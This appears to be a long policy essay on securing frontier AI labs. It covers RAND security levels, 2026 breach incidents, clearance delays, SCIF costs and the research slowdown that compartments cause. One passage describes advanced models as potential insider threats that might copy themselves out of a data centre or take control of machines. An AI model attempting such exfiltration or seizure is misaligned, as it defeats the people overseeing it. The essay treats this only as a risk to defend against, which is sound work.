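The companies' safety frameworks commit them to stronger security as their models become more dangerous, but mostly in general terms. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires extra safeguards during development for any model that has reached its "Critical" threshold, or that the company expects to reach it, even if nobody outside the company will ever use the model. *Closing the AI Security Gap* welcomes the principle but finds the measures and the timetable vague or missing. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommends security levels modelled on RAND's for particular dangerous capabilities, but cautions that one company's precautions achieve little if other developers don't match them. Meta's 2025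 framework promises to protect its most dangerous models from theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable, and a company in a close race could use the commercial condition to justify weaker security.

Several incidents in 2026 involved much simpler failures than a state attack. A few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an access key and used it to reach Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable models. The route stayed open for several weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic closed it within a day of an outside tip, and nobody took any weights. Separately, the company accidentally published source code for its programming tool, Claude Code.

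Three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026) reports that they were taking part in a bug-hunting programme, so the company learned of the weakness from people who meant it no harm. Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that staff had raised concerns about its security since before ChatGPT came out in 2022, in a story AsiaOne ran as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). An attacker needs only one such weak point, and a lab's overall rating can hide it.

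A level 3 lab may also be getting less secure even if its defences stay the same. RAND defines its attackers by headcount and budget, and AI can now do some of the work of skilled hackers. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. If ten criminals with a strong model can do what once took a hundred specialists, a lab needs level 4 defences against attackers RAND would have placed at level 3.

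### What changes at levels 3, 4 and 5

An ordinary company can raise its security part of the way. At level 3 for insights, staff may use only company-managed devices for AI research, and USB drives are banned except under tight control. Software learns each employee's usual behaviour and flags unusual downloads. Managers sort the research into formal compartments, each with a codeword that reveals nothing about its content, and everyone admitted to a compartment signs a separate confidentiality agreement for it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these measures to cause noticeable friction, but think a company could adopt them and keep a recognisable corporate structure. They expect levels 4 and 5 to reshape the organisation.

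The first changes are to the buildings. At level 4, the systems that run the most sensitive work are air-gapped. The rooms around them have no Wi-Fi, and employees leave phones, watches and personal laptops in storage outside. Metal shielding stops radio signals from carrying information out of the most sensitive areas, and devices on the windows generate noise to interfere with listening equipment. Guards may search bags and clothing at the exit. At level 5, the whole facility must meet the American government's standard for a SCIF, and several such facilities may be needed so that researchers in different compartments work in separate buildings.

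Vetting is stricter and more continuous at level 4 than at level 3. A level 3 lab runs background checks on new hires in sensitive roles and randomly inspects desks and devices. A level 4 lab has a security team that combines door records, travel, unusual meetings and message content to look for signs of trouble. Employees with access to the most sensitive insights must report relationships that could expose them to pressure. People in powerful roles must take holidays, partly so that a stand-in might notice something wrong.

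Only level 5 calls for security clearances or an equivalent check. It limits access to the chosen insights to people cleared by a single country, with no routine sharing with foreign colleagues. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider this a more direct defence against planted agents than anything at level 4, though still imperfect.

Compartments also become harder to cross. At level 4, each one has its own encryption keys, so an intruder who controls every machine in one compartment still cannot read the files of another. The operating system labels anything derived from a secret file and blocks it from unapproved destinations, which should catch the kind of copying that Ding did. Two people must approve access to the most sensitive material. Each recipient's copy carries a hidden mark, and some copies contain small deliberate errors, so that a leaked copy can be traced to its recipient.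 At level 5, a researcher in a top compartment belongs to that compartment alone, and moving to another requires a formal review and perhaps a cooling-off period.

Spies can also get in through suppliers. A level 3 lab checks outside software before using it and keeps to fixed versions. At level 4, independent inspectors check the hardware for tampering, and developers are barred from using AI coding assistants that run on another company's computers. That ban could be awkward for a parallel state project, which would probably want to buy the private labs' best models. It would need copies to run on its own computers, and the labs would have to trust it with the weights. At level 5, the compartments buy from different suppliers so one compromised vendor does not expose them all.

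The rules on travel and conversation intrude most on private life. A level 4 researcher needs permission for foreign trips, must submit papers and blog posts for review, and may work remotely only from approved offices. They may not discuss insights even on an encrypted messaging app. A level 5 researcher may not work remotely or discuss insights outside approved secure areas. The project may also forbid some travel and require staff to live on or next to the site.

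Much of this goes beyond what protecting weights would require. A company can keep weights on a few servers and let most employees work normally, but to protect insights it has to restrict the people who know them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore expect security to conflict more with productivity when protecting insights than when protecting weights.

### Dr. Chen asks a question

RAND's study follows a fictional researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data at a frontier lab. Another team has found a recipe that trains models with much less computing power than competitors need. Dr. Chen wants to know how well it works with different mixtures of data, because this affects what her team should collect next.

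At level 2, she may be working from home on an encrypted laptop that the company manages. She has no access to the other team's files, so she asks her manager, who contacts that team's leader. The leader decides that she doesn't need the whole recipe and sends a summary of how its efficiency varies with the data. The arrangement depends on the leader's judgement, because no technical control would stop a careless leader from sending her everything.

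At level 5, the researcher goes to a shielded building, leaves her phone outside and passes a biometric check. She can't contact anyone on the other team because she doesn't know who they are. Her request for a summary goes to administrators who are cleared to know that the request exists but not to see its technical content. In another building, two researchers write the summary together and a security officer reviews it. Two people then take it on a storage device to a fixed handover point, and staff wipe the device afterwards. Anything she writes using the summary carries the same restrictions. She may be searched when she leaves, and she can't discuss her work at home.

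Dr. Chen gets a similar summary at both levels. At level 2, a thief who broke into her account would get that summary and her own team's files, but could then try to break into the account of someone on the other team. At level 5, the thief would need a separate spy or break-in for each compartment. The study doesn't give times for either version, but if the summary left Dr. Chen with a second question, she could message her manager at level 2, while at level 5 the whole procedure would start again.

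### What a government could bring

A company with enough money and patience can take most of the measures on the level 4 list. It can shield a room, cut a network off from the internet, search bags and encrypt its compartments separately. It can also hire people who know how the state protects secrets, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done.

Other measures depend on the state. Only a government can grant a security clearance, and a private lab would need official help to certify a SCIF. Governments also have unpublished information about hostile intelligence services. According to Mehta, Rosen argues that the companies would benefit from classified threat assessments and specialised expertise. A lab could receive all of this help while remaining private.

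A state project's main advantage might be that it doesn't need customers. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on weights and helped to write the study of insights, said in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and ensure that nobody could extract its weights through the connection. Outsiders can also train a cheaper model to imitate a better one's answers. Private labs accept these risks because they make their money by selling access. Thiergart listed as an open question whether a lab at level 5 could keep running its models for users at all. A government could deny outsiders all access to its best model and still get what it wanted from it.

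Government ownership does not by itself put an organisation at level 5. The CIA unit that lost its hacking tools to WikiLeaks would have failed RAND's level 3 for insights because of its handling of removable drives alone. Anne Neuberger, the NSA's chief risk officer at the time of its response to Edward Snowden's disclosures, told AI Frontiers that the agency began to require two authorised people to sign off on decisions about sensitive data and high-risk tasks. It also monitored staff for abnormal behaviour and commissioned independent audits. A new state AI project would inherit this experience, but it would have to set up its buildings, networks and habits quickly and almost from scratch.

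### A standard for level 5

The SL5 Task Force is trying to prepare private labs for level 5 before they need it. It is a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit in California, and brings together about 50 people from AI labs, data-centre operators, chip suppliers and the national security world. Thiergart leads it with Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive. Engineers in its technical track work on machines, networks, software, supply chains and personnel, while executives and officials look for obstacles to adoption.

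According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group wants labs to be able to adopt level 5 within three to six months of deciding to, rather than adopt it immediately. That target is demanding, given that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the necessary buildings alone to take years. Labs could meet it only if they designed their data centres and offices for level 5 well in advance, then ran them under looser rules until they decided to adopt it.

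The Task Force's main planned outputs include a draft technical standard, a roadmap and working prototypes. The undated page gives no publication date for the standard, and no law requires labs to follow it. The Task Force thinks that on the default path, level 5 will probably arrive too late, after AI systems have begun to automate AI research.

In her 2025 talk, Thiergart proposed adapting what the government does well and inventing replacements for the rest, starting with radically simpler computer systems that offer fewer ways in. She called American clearance procedures too slow for the industry and said that the extreme compartmentalisation of classified programmes would make researchers prohibitively less productive. She also said that too many of the labs' technical staff were foreign citizens for an American-only workforce to be realistic. If she is right, a state project that applied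 the usual rules for secret work would be choosing the route to level 5 that slows research most.

Her group also has to guard against AI models, a kind of insider that older security rules were not written to cover. Thiergart wants labs to treat advanced models as potential insider threats, since a misaligned model inside a data centre might try to copy itself out or take control of the machines. A clearance investigation can't vet a model, but a strict air gap would help, and so would limits on which compartments' files the model may read.

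### Is level 5 attainable, and is it worth it?

The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that strong security was needed and would be very costly, though they differed on which point they stressed. They disagreed about when a secret was valuable enough to justify the disruption.

Someone who expects most insights to leak or become obsolete within months could reasonably stop at level 3. The measures required are relatively cheap and address insiders and criminals, and private labs are already close to that level in protecting their weights. On this view, a state project would add little security and considerable delay, and the government could instead require the labs to reach level 3. According to Mehta, Neuberger thinks they should "frankly be required to do a lot more", and some of that could be done through ordinary regulation. But level 3 does not stop a determined state, and a foreign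 intelligence service would want the labs' recent work on code-breaking.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* argues for stronger security only for the most dangerous models. Labs would list every model they run internally, including unreleased versions without safety guardrails. Any model that posed more risk than the best public one would need protection that could stop a level 4 attacker. The government would provide technical help and some of the funding. A lab could test the stricter rules on a few models before extending them, and the essay recommends surveying staff about which rules they would accept. This points towards contracts and shared facilities, with the state protecting part of a private lab, and gives little reason to merge all the labs.

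Nevo thinks level 5 is manageable if only a few people have to work under it. He said a state project would need it only if it was critical to keep out the top-priority operations of a capable adversary such as China. Even then, most researchers do not need to read the full weights, so most would not have to work in a SCIF. This argument is persuasive for weights but harder to apply to insights, because the people who invent a training method can't do their jobs without knowing it. Protecting the project's best ideas at level 5 would therefore require many of its best researchers to work in the SCIF.

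Others doubt that any system could keep out a thousand specialists with a billion dollars for long. RAND's cautious definition of level 5 is compatible with that doubt. On a related problem, Thiergart thinks that no design could contain a superintelligent AI indefinitely, but that strong containment would allow time to find something better. She is more hopeful about defending against human attackers, and argues that labs can at least make an attack much more expensive.

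She also gives a reason to keep the strongest defences even if rivals have caught up and there is little left to steal. Once AI does most AI research, the leading projects could pull ahead very quickly, and successful sabotage might cause one of them to lose the race. A state project would then need its guards and isolated networks more than its compartments, because the purpose would be to keep the training runs going rather than the methods secret.

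If a top state will get in eventually, the project's security can only delay the theft. A training method that takes a spy two years to reach may be obsolete by then. The government would then have to weigh how long its rules delayed a thief against how much they slowed its own researchers.

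## What would that protection cost in money, buildings and staff?

To reach level 4 or 5, a government would have to pay for shielded buildings, guards, background investigations and specially made computers before its researchers did any work at that level. A large budget would cover most of that, but it would do much less to shorten the months staff spend waiting for clearances, and it couldn't make a foreign citizen eligible for one.

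### What the United States spends on secrecy

The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, supervises the American classification system and used to publish a yearly estimate of its cost. The last official total appears to be in ISOO's *2017 Report to the President*. Government agencies spent $18.39 billion on classification in the 2017 fiscal year, 9 per cent more than the year before, and private contractors spent another $1.49 billion. The biggest item, at $6.59 billion, was protecting the computer systems that hold classified information. Security management and planning cost $5.45 billion, physical security $2.63 billion, and personnel security $2.14 billion.

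These figures are rough. ISOO complained that it could not audit or reconstruct the agencies' figures, and its next report left the total out, as Unredacted's *ISOO’s FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019) pointed out. A newer total might also be unreliable. ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) shows the agencies' reported spending on clearance investigations falling from $1.5 billion in 2021 to about $300 million in 2023, then rising to $983 million in 2024. ISOO could not tell whether spending had really changed that much or the agencies had changed how they counted it.

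The 2017 total still shows the rough scale. Agencies and contractors together spent nearly $20 billion on a system in which about four million people hold clearances, or roughly $5,000 per person. Individual costs range from far less than that for someone who opens a classified file twice a year to far more for an analyst who works in a SCIF every day. If security for a researcher in a state AI project cost ten times the average, securing a staff of 500 would cost $25 million a year.

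### Offices are cheap, and nobody knows about the data centre

Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* puts the cost of a SCIF at $350 to $1,000 per square foot. According to Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026), larger SCIFs cost around $500 per square foot, while small or complicated ones often exceed $1,000. The Federal Emergency Management Agency expected to pay $6 million to $8 million for a single facility in Virginia, according to its notice *Buildout of SCIF* (2025).

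If each of the 500 researchers needs 200 square feet, including meeting rooms and corridors, the project would have to build 100,000 square feet, at a cost of $50 million to $100 million. Level 5 might push the cost towards the upper end, because separate compartments may need separate buildings.

These sums are small compared with what frontier labs spend on computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024. The table uses that figure for a lab in 2026, which overstates every share because the leading labs' spending has grown a great deal since 2024. The data-centre rows are illustrative because the true surcharge for security is unknown.

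| Item | Cost | Share of $7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Secure offices for 500 people | $50 million to $100 million, once | 0.7% to 1.4% |
| Security for 500 people, at ten times the average | $25 million a year | 0.4% |
| A $2 billion data centre made 10% dearer | $200 million, once | 3% |
| A $2 billion data centre made twice as dear | $2 billion, once | 29% |

Only the data centre could cost enough to matter, and nobody appears to have published a price for one that meets level 5. The best clues come from Harris and Harris, who interviewed more than 100 specialists for their report on how to build a state project. One security expert who often works with the labs thought even level 4 would take a "massive investment". A former cyber operative called a fully secure AI cluster a "mega-project" and knew of no ultra-secure project of that size.

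Some protection costs very little, though. A former special forces operator who toured a $2 billion data centre with the two authors described an attack that would cost up to $30,000 and disable the site for at least six months. Simple add-ons would block the cheapest versions of that attack. The expensive part of level 5 is likely to be the supply chain, because a government that distrusted Chinese parts would have to find or create other manufacturers of transformers, cooling equipment and server components. Some of the sites labs are now building cost tens of billions of dollars, and a security surcharge would grow with the cost of the site.

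### Eight months for a clearance

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out most American background investigations. In mid-2026 an initial Top Secret clearance for a contractor's employee took 243 days on average, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers. Opening the case took 20 days, investigating it took 97, and deciding whether to grant the clearance took 126. A Secret clearance, one level down, took 197 days.

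These averages cover every case, whereas the government used to report only the fastest 90 per cent, so they do not show that vetting has become slower. But GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that initial Top Secret clearances took longer and longer between the 2022 and 2025 fiscal years. Waits then became shorter, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform. Across the government, the fastest 90 per cent of high-risk cases took 148 days in early 2026, down from 220 the previous summer but still nearly twice the target of 75.

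DCSA's queue has started to grow again, from 98,000 pending investigations in January to more than 152,000 by the middle of the year, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). The official processing times are also not entirely reliable. GAO cites a 2023 review in which an inspector general found that several of seven intelligence organisations had not recorded them accurately.

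Suppose a state project wants 500 researchers, all of whom need Top Secret clearances, and submits every application on the same day. Officials refuse 5 per cent of the applicants. That rate is an assumption, because the 2.9 per cent "rejection rate" in the council's report counts cases that investigators sent back because of errors in the paperwork. Half of the successful applicants get their clearance within eight months, three quarters within ten and nine tenths within a year. These times are also assumptions, but they fit ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026), which says that complicated cases can take a year or longer.

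The right-hand column describes a team in which 30 per cent of the researchers are not American citizens and so cannot apply.

| Months after applying | Researchers with clearances, if all 500 are citizens | Researchers with clearances, if 350 are citizens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 238 | 166 |
| 10 | 356 | 249 |
| 12 | 428 | 299 |
| Eventually | 475 | 333 |

If everyone is a citizen, more than half the team can start after a little over eight months. The mixed team needs just over ten months to reach that point, and a third of its members never start.

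Waiting for clearances could easily cost more than the security itself. A project with computers on the scale of OpenAI's in 2024 would lose about $580 million for every month they stood idle, nearly six times the highest estimate for the secure offices. A sensible government would lend the machines to someone else or time their delivery to match the clearances, but the project would still be delayed.

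### Ways to shorten the wait

Officials can let people start work after a preliminary decision, based on quick checks such as fingerprints, while the full investigation continues. Preliminary decisions for high-risk posts took 24 days in the spring of 2026. The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80 per cent of people being vetted can start before their final result, though only about half of the agencies supplied data. *Time-to-Billing on a Cleared Hire*, a recruiter's guide, reports that temporary clearances for contractors took an average of seven days in 2022.

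Those figures include many jobs that involve few secrets. Kyzer (2024), in *How Long Does It Take to Get a Security Clearance*, notes that many contracts require a final clearance rather than an interim one. A state AI project would have a particularly good reason to require a final clearance, because a new colleague could pick up a valuable insight from a single conversation. People with interim clearances could still work on published methods or build software tools on an unclassified network.

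The government could also process the project's clearances first. Its 500 cases would be about a third of one per cent of DCSA's mid-2026 backlog, so this would not delay other applicants much. Harris and Harris want a separate clearance process. National security professionals told them that the existing one is too slow and overlooks useful evidence, including material that anyone can find online. If the professionals are right, a new process could be faster and better at catching spies, although officials would have to design and staff it first.

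The project could also hire people who already hold clearances. Within the Pentagon, officials take about two days to accept a clearance when someone moves to a post that requires the same level or lower. Few of the best AI researchers are likely to hold a clearance, so this would help more with hiring engineers, guards and administrators. However, DCSA now checks cleared staff continuously by computer for signs of trouble, and contractors have complained that an unresolved alert can stop an employee from joining a new programme, with no deadline for settling it.

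People who work in a SCIF also need approval, beyond a Top Secret clearance, for the particular kind of intelligence kept there. At a March 2026 meeting, contractors on NISPPAC (2026), a committee that advises the government on industrial security, said that problems with this approval had gone unresolved for more than a year.

### Buildings that nobody may use yet

Construction can continue while the investigators work. A finished SCIF can't open until an accrediting official approves it, according to NAVFAC's *SCIF SAPF Criteria* (2022), a guide from the US navy's construction command. The official reviews the design, inspects the site and has the room tested. Builders who involve the official only at the end may have to open up finished walls, so the guide calls for accreditation to start at the planning stage.

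Bryan Construction, which builds these facilities, advertises four to six months for approvals, design and construction if the client involves it early. It says the process takes 18 to 24 months elsewhere. The company has an interest in promoting its speed, so its estimate is best read as what a well-run, modest job might achieve. FEMA allowed two years for its Virginia facility. The standards are also getting stricter and requiring more protection against stray radio signals, so a project that copied an older design might have to rebuild parts of the facility within a few years.

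A state project could begin in existing facilities. The Energy Department's national laboratories have secure buildings and staff who know how to run them. A service described at the NISPPAC meeting lets small contractors and universities do secret and top-secret work on a provider's systems without building their own facility. Either option could house the first hundred researchers, though a whole frontier project would not fit comfortably.

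Data centres take longer. The security expert who spoke to Harris and Harris thought that level 4 would take at least one and a half to two years, and that level 5 would almost certainly require new facilities. Shielding and the spacing between cables and pipes have to be part of the original design. The AI chips might also need changes, which designers settle years before delivery. The Taiwanese company ASPEED makes about 70 per cent of the small management chips on server boards, which keep running even when the server is off. An intruder who controlled them could reach almost everything else, and a trusted replacement would take time to develop.

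The estimates date from April 2025. Unlike a company, a government could use emergency powers to shorten the wait for transformers and other back-ordered parts. Those powers would do little for a part that no trusted factory yet makes.

### Who may work there

With narrow exceptions, only American citizens can get American security clearances, and the field depends heavily on people born elsewhere. A senior researcher at a leading US lab told Harris and Harris that "well over 50%" of frontier-lab researchers were foreign-born and that a fairly high share were Chinese nationals, though this is one person's estimate. The think tank MacroPolo counted researchers with papers accepted at a leading AI conference in 2022 and found that nearly half of the top tier worldwide came from China. AI Frontiers cites that figure when it warns that a project might fail to complete checks on many of the people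 it wanted. Among the top-tier researchers working at American institutions, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States.

Eligibility depends on citizenship, but none of these numbers measures the share of non-citizens. MacroPolo recorded where people first studied, and many who came to America as students have since become citizens. The 30 per cent in the worked example could be too high or too low. If the true share were half, the project would end up with about 238 of its 500 researchers.

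Citizenship does not guarantee a clearance either. Investigators look closely at relatives and property abroad, because a foreign government can use them as leverage. Former intelligence officials told Harris and Harris that the Chinese state does this systematically, starting with small penalties, such as blocking a relative's career opportunity, and escalating to confiscation or imprisonment. They said it also targets some US citizens of Chinese origin. The sources are anonymous and outsiders can't check how common the practice is, but a project would have to take the possibility seriously. An American researcher whose parents live in Shanghai might wait far longer than 243 days, or be refused, without having done anything wrong.

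The usual way around the citizenship rule is to grant waivers. In the United States, Limited Access Authorization lets non-citizens with rare skills see particular classified material. Harris and Harris want to expand it aggressively. It currently stops at Secret and excludes intelligence information, so it would not admit anyone to the most sensitive compartments, though the president could change the rules by executive order. Each waiver would also weaken the protection that the citizenship rule is supposed to provide, and officials would be granting waivers to the people with the most valuable knowledge.

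Heavy suspicion can also drive away people the government wants to keep. The US Department of Justice ran the China Initiative from 2018 to 2022 to fight economic espionage. Many of its cases were against academics accused of hiding ties to Chinese institutions from the agencies that funded them. Near the end of the programme, the sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. In the results, published in 2023, some 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country.

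The survey measured thoughts of leaving, not departures, and people who felt threatened may have been more likely to answer it. Xie's team also found that departures of such scientists rose after 2018, but China was offering better jobs in those years and the pandemic disrupted everyone's plans. The scientists were also academics, and many would not have wanted classified work under any conditions. The finding matters to a state AI project mainly because the project can lose researchers who never leave the country, since a private lab nearby could hire everyone it refused or frightened off.

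### Who would want to

The General Schedule, the pay scale for most white-collar federal staff, tops out at just under $200,000 a year. The New York Times reported that in 2025 Meta offered one 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years. Offers like that are rare, but ordinary pay at the labs is also far above the federal scale. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's average stock award that year at about $1.5 million per employee.

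The government could afford to compete on pay. Paying 500 researchers $1.5 million each would cost $750 million a year, or 11 per cent of the $7 billion compute bill. The obstacle is the pay law, which the government has long avoided by using contractors. They run most of the Energy Department's national laboratories. On many contracts, a company may charge the government only about $670,000 a year for any one employee, but agencies can make exceptions for scientists and engineers. A private lab working under contract could also offer shares, which a government agency cannot match.

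Location and living conditions may be harder to fix. Harris and Harris recommend building new sites far from dense cities because eavesdroppers would find it harder to hide there. Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would go to a start-up instead. Many would have working partners and children at school, and they would also face searches and travel limits. The Performance Accountability Council concedes that many qualified candidates have already passed up government work to avoid vetting.

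A ban on publishing would have put off more researchers ten years ago than it would now, because private labs have become much more secretive. Secrecy in a state project would still harm a researcher's career more. A researcher leaving a private lab can usually say which model they worked on, but someone leaving a classified project might be unable to tell a future employer what they achieved, and would have to submit related writing for government review for the rest of their life.

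Some researchers would join anyway. Harris and Harris suspect that many of the best would put up with a remote, closely watched site because they see their work as a calling and would hate to be left behind. This is a guess, as is Ball's prediction, and each is probably right about different people. Young, single researchers and those already worried about Chinese espionage would be easier to recruit than a 40-year-old with a family in San Francisco. A project that attracted mostly one kind of person might have enough staff but still lack experience with very large training runs.

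The government's strongest offer would be computing power that nobody else has. Researchers at the labs compete for chips, and a project with several times as many could attract people who wouldn't join for patriotism or pay. The government might also restrict private labs' access to computing power. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that the Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies. On a literal reading, the state could claim so much computing power that no private lab could train a frontier model. It is disputed whether this would be feasible without Congress or the courts. Such a move would also end the domestic race by force, and researchers who couldn't join the project or find chips at home might well go abroad.

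### The first shortage

A project would notice the shortage of eligible people as soon as its recruiters listed whom to hire, before it started building secure rooms. It could borrow rooms and speed up clearances for a small fraction of its compute budget. It would have no similar shortcut for hiring an expert in large training runs who holds a Chinese or Indian passport, unless the government relaxed the citizenship rule meant to protect its secrets.

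The order changes if the government demands level 5 computers from the start. New data centres and trusted components would then take two years or more, and most of the staff would have their clearances by then. A government in a hurry would be more likely to train its first models on less secure computers, accepting the risk of theft, while it built the level 5 data centres.

The harm from the citizenship rule also depends on the kind of project. The rule would do the most harm if the state absorbed a lab, because it would split teams that already work well together. A parallel project would have no such teams to split, but it would have to recruit from a smaller pool than its rival. Under a contract, the company could put its American staff in the closed building and leave everyone else where they were. The two groups would still need each other's results, so someone would have to decide,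 question by question, what the people inside could tell the people outside.

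## How does dividing researchers into compartments slow their work?

A cleared researcher who works in the secure building may still be unable to see the results she needs, because the people who have them are in another compartment. Most of the resulting delays are short, but they add up because AI research consists of many small experiments, and researchers often choose each one after seeing how the last turned out.

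The best list of these delays comes from Dan Braun, who wrote it in 2025 while at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. He thinks many people in the field strongly underestimate how much strict security would slow research. His list is informed opinion, with no measurements or estimate of the total slowdown. The labs seem to share his view. According to *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, an interview with a former OpenAI researcher, they avoid the measures most likely to keep spies out because these would slow them down relative to competitors.

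### One experiment from idea to result

Suppose a researcher thinks a small change to how training adjusts a model's weights would prevent the sudden failures that sometimes ruin a long run. She wants to try it on a small model first.

A researcher who wants to test a change starts by finding out whether anyone has already tried it. In a lab without compartments, she can ask in a company chat channel and may have an answer within the hour. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use this kind of exchange to illustrate no compartmentalisation, since a helpful colleague might paste an entire training recipe where dozens of people can read it. In a compartmented project, she can freely ask only the people in her own compartment. Another team may have already run the same test and found that the change fails on large models, but its members don't know she is asking.

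A researcher who asks for help outside her compartment may attract attention. At RAND's level 3, software monitors what passes between compartments and raises an alert the first time one team sends material to another. A researcher whose idea draws on several fields would request material from many compartments, which would make her look like a spy collecting secrets. If the alerts led to awkward interviews with security staff, people would learn to ask less.

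Next she needs approval for the experiment and for the software it requires. AI researchers use a lot of free software, some of it maintained by a single volunteer. The project can inspect each program before letting it in, or its engineers can write their own version. Braun points out that home-made tools are risky too. Fewer people have used them and found their flaws, and the engineers who write them are additional insiders.

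The researcher may then have to write her code without the project's newest model, because nobody yet knows whether it is safe to trust. Braun wrote that this might not seem a serious drawback in 2025 but would become one when models performed as well as AI researchers. AI agents can now finish a day's programming on their own, so which model she may use already matters a good deal. Each compartment may also need its own copy of the AI assistant, so that code does not leak between teams.

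During the run, the monitoring software may flag an unusual download as theft and lock the researcher out of her workspace until someone confirms the alarm was false. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would allow no exceptions to the rules at level 5, even if the project's systems were down.

When the run finishes, she may not be able to take the data out of the secure network. Rules on exporting data affect some kinds of research much more than others. A test score is a few characters long, and a security officer can check it at a glance. Interpretability researchers, who study the calculations inside a model to learn how it reaches its answers, may need far more data. Suppose a model has 100 layers, and each passes on 10,000 two-byte numbers for every fragment of text. Recording all of them takes two megabytes per fragment, so a million fragments, or roughly ten novels, would fill two terabytes.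 The weights of a trillion-weight model take up the same space, so an officer who checked only the file's size could not tell the recording from a stolen model. The researcher could analyse the recording inside the network, but only with the tools and colleagues available there.

Finally, she discusses the result with the few people allowed to hear it and decides what to try next. The table adds up the time for each step. The numbers are invented because nobody seems to have published real ones.

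| Step | Working days in an open lab | Working days in a compartmented project |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out whether anyone has tried it | 1 | 3 |
| Getting approval and software | 1 | 5 |
| Writing the code | 2 | 4 |
| Training the small model | 5 | 5 |
| Extracting and analysing the data | 1 | 3 |
| Discussing what to do next | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 11 | 22 |

If every experiment depends on the one before, the researcher completes 20 in a working year of 220 days at the open lab and ten in the compartmented project. She loses less if she can run several unrelated experiments at once, because one can train while another waits for approval. The proportional slowdown is also smaller for large training runs. If the run took 60 days instead of five, the same delays would lengthen the experiment from 66 days to 77, an increase of a sixth. Compartments would therefore do the most harm to small, exploratory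 experiments, which researchers run quickly to see whether an idea deserves a larger test.

### Repeated failures and lower morale

If her idea fails, other compartments may not find out, and they may later waste time on it themselves. Suppose ten compartments work on related problems, and each has a one in five chance of thinking of any given bad idea. For every 100 such ideas, the compartments would run about 200 tests between them. In an open project, where the first team to fail told the others, 89 tests would be enough. (Nobody would think of the other 11 ideas.)

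Failed experiments are much of the work in AI, and published costs often leave them out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, a figure that excluded earlier research and test runs. In a compartmented project, separate teams would pay to run some of the same failed experiments.

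Braun also expects morale to fall. Many AI companies move fast partly because their staff believe in a common mission, and that belief may weaken when teams can't talk to one another and security rules keep interrupting their work. The effect would probably take months to show, but it could then slow every other step, and the people with the best offers elsewhere would be the first to leave.

### Fewer conversations

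A group of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who could talk to each other, so a project with 1,000 people has 499,500 pairs. If managers divide it into ten sealed groups of 100, each group has 4,950 pairs and the whole project has 49,500, about 90 per cent fewer than before.

Most of those conversations would never have happened, because few people talk to 999 colleagues. The actual loss depends on where the managers draw the boundaries. If four fifths of the useful conversations already took place within the future compartments, sealing those compartments would remove only a fifth. But some of that fifth could be especially valuable, because AI researchers often combine methods from several areas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore expect the level 5 rule that nobody may belong to two top compartments to be particularly hard to apply. One of their example boundaries would separate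 new network designs from methods of processing training data, but a new design might show its strengths only with the right data.

A few go-betweens could restore some of the contact. If one person from each of the ten groups could talk to their counterparts in the other nine, every group would be linked to every other by adding only 45 pairs of people who can talk. Those ten people would also know more than anyone else, so a foreign intelligence service would try to recruit them first.

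### Smaller leaks, but just as many

Compartments cause these delays but give some protection against leaks. Suppose each person has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking something in a given year, independently of everyone else. If *p* is each person's chance of leaking, the chance that all *n* people keep quiet is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That is about 63 per cent for 1,000 people and about 10 per cent for 100.

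Dividing the 1,000 people into ten compartments limits what each person can reveal, but it leaves the figure at 63 per cent because just as many people could leak.

| | 1,000 people, no compartments | 1,000 people in ten compartments | 100 people, no compartments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one leak in a year | 63% | 63% | 10% |
| Share of the secrets each person knows | All | One tenth | All |
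| Average share of the secrets lost in a year | 63% | 10% | 10% |

The last row assumes that the secrets divide evenly and that a leaker reveals everything they know. On that measure, the compartmented project does as well as a project a tenth of its size. The small project usually loses nothing but sometimes loses everything, while the large one loses some of its secrets in most years but almost never all of them. A government that feared a rival copying its whole training process might therefore prefer the large, compartmented project. But if it had one short, valuable idea that would work in anyone's model, it would do better to tell fewer people.

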